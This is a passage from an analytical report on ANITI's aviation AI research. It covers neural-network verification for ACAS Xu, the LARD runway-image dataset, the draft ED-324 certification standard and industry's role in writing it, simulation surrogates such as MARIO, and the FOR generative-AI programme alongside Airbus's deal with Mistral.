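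Variable speeds make the safety net much larger. Even with the Deel-Lip networks, about 2.6 million boxes remain unproved. Damour and colleagues stored each box as its lower and upper corners, which takes ten numbers in five dimensions, or 40 bytes. Stored this way, the list of boxes alone would take about 104 megabytes, more than thirty times the 3 megabytes ANITI gives for the networks. A more compact encoding would reduce this, but the unproved boxes would still account for much of the memory.

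The networks also tend to fail where accuracy matters most, when the drone has to turn. Boniol and colleagues, who work at ISAE-SUPAERO and ONERA in Toulouse, compared five of the original networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables 92% to 99% of the time when the drone was clear of conflict, but only 57% to 70% of the time when it had to turn. Damour and colleagues' own networks reached about 95% overall, but they could still have the same weakness, because most of the situations in that average require no turn.

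Boniol and colleagues propose using decision diagrams here instead of neural networks. They encode each situation in 30 bits and build a chain of yes-or-no questions, merging branches that lead to the same answers. Their diagram for one of the five tables has 483,638 nodes and gives exactly the same advisories. It leaves out the underlying costs, which partly explains its smaller size, but it makes no approximation errors and so needs no safety net.

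ACAS Xu may therefore not need machine learning. It is still a useful test case because engineers know the right answer in every situation. In *DEEL AI Certification workgroup*, Pagetti (2022) described it as the simplest situation for that reason. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, also built a safety net for simplified open-source versions of the system, but complained that the Toulouse group had not published enough detail for anyone to reproduce its work.

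### LARD: runway images for landing by camera

Landing by camera is closer to what aircraft makers want from machine learning, and no table exists for it. ANITI divides the task into three steps: finding the runway in the image, locating precise features such as its corners, and calculating the aircraft's position from them.

Training the first step requires many aerial images of runways, and no suitable open collection existed until Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) created one in *LARD*. Three of the seven authors worked for Airbus, two for ONERA, and one each for the consultancy Scalian and IRT Saint Exupéry. In November 2023, the training set contained only synthetic images, which showed 33 runways and were made with Google Earth Studio and Microsoft Flight Simulator. The test set had synthetic images of 79 runways and real landing footage of 38. People labelled the real footage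 by hand. For the synthetic images, the software that generates them calculates geometrically where the runway's corners appear.

The generator also helps developers match the data to the system's operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system may operate. For landing, these include a cone of positions from which the aircraft may approach. Developers choose where to place the virtual camera, so they can spread images across the cone and show an authority which parts they have covered. *LARD 2.0* (2026) narrows the cone, divides it into segments and adds hundreds of airports with several runways. Its labels distinguish runways inside the domain from those in an extended version of it.

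Conditions other than position also matter. In 2019 the chair listed poor light, smoke, haze and reflections from water among the hazards for camera-based navigation. These are harder than position to sample evenly from satellite pictures.

### Why the proofs do not carry over to images

The method used for ACAS Xu depends on cutting the ranges of five inputs into intervals. A small image can have 49,152 inputs, and cutting each range in half gives 2^49,152 boxes, a number with almost 14,800 digits, which is too many for any solver to check one by one.

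The other difficulty is knowing what to prove, which faster computers would not solve. For ACAS Xu, the table provides the correct answer for every box, but nobody has a formula that separates all images of runways from all other images. In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) write that a central obstacle is the lack of a mathematical model linking the aircraft's position to the camera's image. They add that existing tools can check only simple properties, such as whether small changes to the input leave the output stable.

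Researchers have therefore mostly settled for proving that a network's output is stable under small changes to particular images. *VerifIoU* (2024) extends this kind of proof to object detection, where the output is a box around the runway. The usual score for a box is the area it shares with the correct box, divided by the total area the two cover. A proof can give a lower limit on this score for all small changes to one image, but not for the next image the camera takes.

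Statistical guarantees are an alternative. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) uses conformal prediction, which widens the predicted box so that it contains the runway in a chosen share of cases. The margin is calibrated on images in which the runway's position is known, and the guarantee holds on average over future images that resemble them. In a 2022 presentation, Pagetti described a guarantee for each image as the ideal, but noted that it requires knowing the distribution of inputs.

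Average results also fall far short of aviation's safety targets. In the chair's 2019 example of an aircraft finding its way around an airport, the system was allowed to give a wrong position without detecting the error at most once in ten million flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 30 million hours without such a failure. A camera system will need other safeguards around the network, so the chair's work on monitors matters as much as its proofs.

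### The draft standard and who writes it

Companies usually obtain certification by following a standard that the authority accepts as a way of meeting its rules. For machine learning, that standard is meant to be ED-324, also numbered ARP6983. EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE have been preparing it since 2019 in a joint committee, known in Europe as WG-114. The standard covers the whole development process, from defining the operating conditions and managing data to checking the network on its final hardware.

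Members of the chair help write the standard, mainly the part on implementation, which is the subject of their work on ACETONE. Sandrine Serres of Airbus and Fateh Kaakai of Thales lead the committee, and both companies are ANITI partners. In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) tried out the draft standard by building a certification argument for ACAS Xu. They disclosed that some of them were active members of the committee.

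The standard, ED-324, is late. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025, when SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) moved the target to the third quarter. By late 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the standard as a draft, due on 31 December.

The rules of the European regulator, EASA, are not final either. Its first proposal, dated 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026), covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, and refers to the draft of ED-324. Comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the proposal was still waiting for EASA's responses in September. A second proposal, which will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation, was still to come. In June EASA published a draft concept paper on advanced automation, where people have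 little or no part in real-time decisions. A drone that chooses its own emergency landing site would probably fall into that category, so the first proposal would not cover it.

Airbus will eventually need EASA's approval for systems like those the chair studies. Meanwhile, its employees lead the research, develop a verification tool and help to write the standard. EUROCAE defends such arrangements by arguing that standards should draw on its members' expertise and respond to industry's needs. The argument is strong in this field because few people outside the industry know both how a flight computer executes a neural network and what evidence is needed for certification. A standard written without the industry's help could easily require something impossible or miss a real hazard. Regulators and universities also contribute to the committee, and non-members could comment on the draft.

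The risk is that the standard will come to require whatever the companies helping to write it can already deliver. Companies have also helped to develop EASA's proposal. According to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, the rulemaking group behind it includes Amazon, Thales, CAE and Boeing, as well as the American regulator. EASA acts as a check on the companies because it decides whether to accept the standard, but it is not fully detached. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) mentions the agency's involvement in WG-114.

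The ACAS Xu work is some evidence that industry doesn't always push for weaker tests. Researchers from industry and ONERA chose a stricter requirement than the ten properties that others were checking. But they had an accepted table to compare against, whereas for landing by camera somebody must decide how often a system may miss a runway and in what weather it must work, and stricter requirements will cost the manufacturer more. Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that technical standards for factory machinery cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. The same division of labour would make sense for aircraft. EASA should set the level of safety, and engineers from Airbus and Thales are well placed to say how to demonstrate it.

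## AI for engineering work: faster simulation and generative AI

ANITI's partners also want AI for use in the design office. Two of the institute's integrative programmes work on this: PhysimAI covers the simulation of engineering systems, and FOR covers generative AI for technical work. Aviation authorities do not approve such tools the way they approve onboard aircraft software, so companies can adopt them sooner. Commercial suppliers can also sell these tools, and Airbus signed an agreement with one supplier in May 2026.

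### How a surrogate model saves time

To simulate airflow around a wing or through an engine, engineers divide the space into millions of small cells and use a computer to solve the equations of fluid motion across them. According to Bauerheim (2026), in *Surrogate modeling using INR and uncertainty quantification*, this takes between a thousand and ten million processor hours. Each run covers one shape in one flight condition, so finding the best shape may take hundreds of runs.

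A surrogate model is a fast approximation of a slow simulation. Engineers choose a set of cases spread across the range of interest, simulate each in full and fit the surrogate to the results. *Learning Large Scale Industrial Physics Simulations* (Casenave, 2025) describes how Safran's research centre did this to learn how uncertainty about temperature affects the stress and permanent deformation in a turbine blade. The 200 full simulations took seven days and nine hours on 48 processor cores. Safran then ran the surrogate 1,008 times, about 600 times as fast as the original and with errors of 1–2%. At the original speed, those runs would have taken another 37 days.

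Safran's blade surrogate still solves the physical equations, in a much reduced form, whereas a neural network usually solves none. Training only brings the network's output close, on average, to the simulated pressures and speeds, unless the researchers add other requirements. If 10 kilograms of air enter and leave a duct every second, a network that predicts 10 entering and 9.9 leaving has a very small error, but it leaves a tenth of a kilogram of air unaccounted for every second.

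Researchers can penalise such violations during training or design the method so that some of them cannot occur. For flow around a wing section, another Safran method adds up patterns extracted from earlier simulations. The air touching the surface is at rest in every pattern, so it is also at rest in any sum.

Small datasets cause a different problem. According to Bauerheim, engineers usually have between ten and a thousand simulations to train on, so a surrogate will often be given a design unlike any in its training data, and it will still return an answer. Engineers therefore need an estimate of how far to trust each prediction. One method trains several networks separately and measures how much they disagree, which works well but multiplies the computation needed for training. Another, called ZigZag, needs less computation because it uses a single network. It runs the network twice,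 first on the design and a zero, then on the design and the first answer. A large gap between the two answers suggests that the prediction may be unreliable.

Foglia and colleagues (2025), in *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?*, extended this idea to separate uncertainty due to missing data from noise in the data. For the forces on a wing section, the uncertainty due to missing data stayed small at the angles covered in training and grew rapidly outside them. In a test on 780 measurements of drone propeller noise, the estimate was higher for data withheld from training, but the increase was smaller when those data lay between cases used in training.

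Engineers can also use a warning like this to choose which case to simulate next, so that they use processor time where the surrogate is least reliable. In February 2026 Bauerheim described this selection step as ongoing work for the type of network used in PhysimAI. None of these estimates covers the difference between the simulation and real airflow, which engineers still have to measure in wind tunnels and flight tests.

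### Who proposed the topics

Companies brought simulation problems to ANITI early on. Gamboa and Gratton (2020), in *AI and physical models*, listed the projects that their two chairs had under way with partners:

- **Safran** wanted machine learning to speed up fluid simulation, and a doctoral student, Virgile Foy, was starting work with the company.
- **Thales** had a project on uncertainty in machine learning and satellite positioning (GPS).
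- **Airbus and Atos**, a computing company, wanted faster solvers for equations that describe change over time.
- **Liebherr** wanted to know which cases to simulate when building a learned model.

According to the same presentation, a third chair, on automated design, worked with biotechnology companies on enzymes for recycling plastic. Those companies had not joined ANITI, because health and the environment were outside its scope at the time.

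Three years later, Gamboa and Gratton (2023) wrote in *AI and Physical Models* that most of the group's doctoral topics came from industrial partners. Of its 20 doctoral students, 14 had CIFRE contracts, including all six working on surrogates but only one of the five working on optimisation. No other part of ANITI has such direct evidence that companies chose the research questions.

They did not necessarily choose the methods. Some of the group's main results were general mathematics, such as a better way to combine a forecast with new observations. It reduced the error from 0.193 to 0.177 on a standard toy model of the atmosphere. Not all the applied problems came from aerospace. One, from the French atomic energy commission, involved a program that simulates severe reactor accidents. A third of its runs failed, and the researchers looked for the inputs responsible.

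The early aerospace projects are hard to track. In 2023 Safran was still a partner and Foy had a CIFRE contract. Atos had two CIFRE theses, but Gamboa and Gratton listed Airbus only for a "discussion" about AI in simulation. They did not name Thales, though their list was open-ended. It is unclear what became of Thales's positioning project.

### PhysimAI and the chairs around it

In November 2024 Gratton and Redon presented the simulation programme as AI4SAVE, and ANITI later renamed it PhysimAI. It originally aimed to make simulation fast and accurate, guarantee limits on the size of errors, and learn from few simulations. ANITI now also plans to combine AI with existing simulation software and to develop its code in the open, partly to make transfer to industry easier. Paul Novello of IRT Saint Exupéry leads the programme, and Bauerheim says it will test its models on realistic industrial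 cases.

The companies involved are probably Airbus, Liebherr and Vitesco, which Kopaničáková names in *HAISLED* as partners in a collaboration on surrogate modelling for industrial design, led by Novello. HAISLED is one of ANITI's international chairs, with Alena Kopaničáková as principal investigator and Bauerheim and Novello as co-chairs. One of its ideas is to use a neural network to speed up a conventional solver instead of replacing it. The solver keeps running until its equations balance, so a poor prediction from the network should make it slower but not less accurate.

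*Towards scalable surrogate models based on Neural Fields* (Catalani, Fesquet and colleagues, 2025), from Airbus and ISAE-SUPAERO, presents MARIO, a neural network that predicts the pressure at any point on an aircraft's surface. Its inputs are the point's position, the aircraft's speed and angle to the airflow, and the settings of the control surfaces. Because MARIO treats each point separately, the researchers could train it on about 2% of the surface points at a time and still use it on all 454,404.

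MARIO predicted the pressure over the whole aircraft in 0.07 seconds, where the full simulation took about 19 hours on 64 processors. Its average error in lift was 3.12%. Within the range of conditions covered in training, the error was below 0.5%, but near the edge of that range, close to the speed of sound, it misplaced the shock wave on the wing. Training and validation used 105 full simulations, or about 128,000 processor hours, so MARIO is worthwhile only if engineers need to examine many more than 105 cases.

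A second test, on two-dimensional wing sections, exposed a more serious weakness. Catalani and colleagues checked whether MARIO ranked the designs in the right order, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. It scored 0.997 for lift but only 0.102 for drag. That was better than the rival networks, but an engineer looking for a low-drag shape would have learned almost nothing from it. Drag depends heavily on a very thin layer of air next to the surface, which is hard to predict. The researchers had already given the network an extra input marking that layer, and without it the drag error was six times as large.

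Whether MARIO counts as a result of ANITI is debatable. Catalani and colleagues credit a CIFRE doctorate sponsored by Airbus and ISAE-SUPAERO, and do not mention ANITI. But Bauerheim, a co-author, presented the same family of networks in a talk on HAISLED and PhysimAI. The programme may be bringing together work that Airbus was already paying for, much as ANITI did with DEEL in 2019.

Safran also has strong expertise of its own. *NeurIPS 2024 ML4CFD Competition* (Yagoubi, Danan and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest in which about 240 teams had 103 simulations of wing sections to learn from. Safran's method, which uses classical statistics and no deep learning, came first with 84.7 points out of 100, and MARIO came third with 71.2. The original simulator scored 82.5. It was perfectly accurate by definition, so Safran's method beat it only because the score also rewarded speed.

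The results of a contest run by ONERA show how much remains to be done. *Neural Field Ensembles for Aerodynamic Surface Prediction* (Salesses, Sainvitu and Benamara, 2026) describes the winning entry, from the Belgian research centre Cenaero, which used the same type of network as MARIO. Entrants had 312 simulations of an airliner, including some in conditions close to a stall. Cenaero scored 8.81 out of 10 and was the only entrant to beat ONERA's best model, which scored 8.64. Half the score measures the overall fit and half the error in the worst case. If Cenaero's overall fit was nearly perfect, its score implies a worst-case error of about 24%. Bauerheim said in February that researchers are "still far from replacing CFD" (computational fluid dynamics).

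ANITI uses its categories loosely. UQPhysAI, François Bachoc's former chair on uncertainty in physical and AI systems, was an individual chair rather than an industrial one, yet ANITI named four "industrial partners" for it: Airbus, Liebherr, Vitesco and ONERA, which is a public laboratory. Bachoc lists eight members, none from the three companies, and both doctoral students split their time between ONERA and Toulouse's mathematics institute.

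ANITI lists the same three companies for HAISLED, and Novello belongs to both chairs, so ANITI may be describing a single collaboration twice. Of the 19 chairs, more than the six industrial ones therefore have links with companies, but it is hard to tell from the phrase "industrial partner" how strong a link is. Vitesco's presence also supports the guess that Schaeffler came to ANITI by absorbing Vitesco.

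### FOR: generative AI for technical knowledge

Aerospace and defence companies hold huge numbers of specifications, test reports and maintenance procedures, and an engineer may need one paragraph from one of them. FOR, which IRT Saint Exupéry launched in 2024, aims to make generative AI reliable enough for this kind of work. IRT Saint Exupéry's *Hybrid gen AI for critical processes* divides the research into four pillars:

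- **Specialised embeddings.** An embedding turns a passage of text into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. A search tool can then find the passages closest to a question and give them to a language model, which writes the answer. General-purpose embeddings may handle a company's part numbers and abbreviations badly.
- **Rose LLM.** This is a language model whose developers would control what knowledge it stores. It would work mainly with the documents it receives, not with facts remembered from training, and it should need less computing power.
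- **Hybrid action models.** A "large action model" plans and carries out whole tasks, as an AI agent does. FOR wants to connect such models to tools for logic and for managing knowledge.
- **Benchmarks for action models.** Existing tests check whether an agent completed its task. FOR also wants to examine the reasoning, because an invented step in a critical process could be dangerous.

The plan has nine projects, including several on action models and one on retrieving documents. It also includes releasing open datasets that resemble company data, which would let researchers work on realistic problems without seeing confidential files. Gratton and Redon's summary of FOR for ANITI devotes more space to academic questions, such as how to audit language models and measure their bias, while IRT Saint Exupéry concentrates on what companies can deploy.

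IRT Saint Exupéry estimates that FOR needs more than €90 million, with €60 million in France and €30 million in Quebec. That would make it three times as large as DEEL's first phase. But only three projects have started, with a combined budget of €12 million: €5 million for one on better embeddings, and €3.5 million each for IRMA and RAKEL. Companies and ANITI co-finance them alongside the state's regular funding for the technological research institutes. The table shows the planned sources of the French money, with amounts calculated from the published percentages.

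| Planned source | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 34% | €20.4 million |
| France 2030, competitive funding | 33% | €19.8 million |
| DGA and "EDF" | 17% | €10.2 million |
| AI clusters | 8% | €4.8 million |
| Horizon Europe | 8% | €4.8 million |

"EDF" probably means the European Defence Fund here, not the electricity company, because it is listed on the same line as the defence agency DGA. If so, defence funding would cover about a sixth of the French programme. If ANITI paid the clusters' entire share, FOR would take almost a quarter of the institute's €20 million state grant. It is unclear how much of the remaining €78 million FOR has secured. More than 20 partners have committed themselves, but IRT Saint Exupéry does not say to what.

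Part of the case for FOR is already out of date. After the 2024 launch, IRT Saint Exupéry wrote that language-model agents would be the next revolution in business, but that "they don't work yet". This is no longer true, at least for software. By late 2026, agents often complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Programming suits agents because they can run the code and see whether it works. An agent that revises a maintenance procedure has no such test, and a mistake may go unnoticed until a mechanic follows the instructions.

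FOR's benchmarks are therefore still worth building. The Cour des comptes warned that research directions could become obsolete, and that risk is greater for FOR's plans for a new language model and for making agents work at all.

### What Airbus can buy instead

On 28 May 2026, Airbus (2026) announced a partnership with Mistral AI, a French developer of language models. Airbus will buy licences for all of Mistral's products and can run them on its own computers, including for military work. It will also get access to Mistral's leading researchers and influence over future products. Quartz (2026) reported a five-year term, which Airbus did not mention in its announcement.

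The planned uses overlap with much of what Airbus does through ANITI. They include writing technical documents, which FOR covers, and optimising aircraft parts with AI-driven simulation, which PhysimAI covers. Airbus and Mistral will also explore object recognition on board aircraft, which is close to the subject of DEEL and the certification chair. Some of the work has already begun.

Competition is most direct in simulation. A day before the Airbus announcement, Mistral (2026) presented models that predict physical behaviour in seconds, based on the work of Emmi AI, a company it had just acquired. It named Airbus and Safran as partners. The Next Web's *Mistral launches Industrial Engineering AI with Airbus, BMW and EDF* reported that Mistral did not disclose the value of its contracts, and described it as an open question whether Mistral's tools would replace the customers' own AI programmes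 or run alongside them.

FOR describes itself as a joint response to the dominant suppliers of generative AI and lists sovereignty among its goals. Mistral weakens this argument, one of FOR's main ones, because it is French and its models run on Airbus's own machines, which already meets much of the need for sovereignty. It is hard to see why Airbus would also want to help fund Rose LLM, unless that model turns out to be much cheaper to run or easier to control.

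A public programme is better placed to test such products. Mistral says that engineers should keep conventional solvers for verification and unusual cases, so someone has to find out where its models stop being reliable. A supplier has an interest in the answer. Airbus can run its own tests, but it has little reason to publish them, and an authority or a smaller manufacturer could not easily check the results. Open benchmarks and published methods for estimating uncertainty would be useful whichever supplier a company chose. This supports PhysimAI's work on errors and FOR's work on benchmarks more than it supports building rival models.

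Airbus is large enough to negotiate its own influence over a supplier's plans, whereas on ANITI's steering committee it shares influence with Thales and Schaeffler. A smaller equipment maker is unlikely to get the same terms from a supplier, so it may gain more than Airbus does from an open toolbox and a shared doctoral student. However, losing Airbus's money and engineers would harm the programmes more than losing any other partner's.
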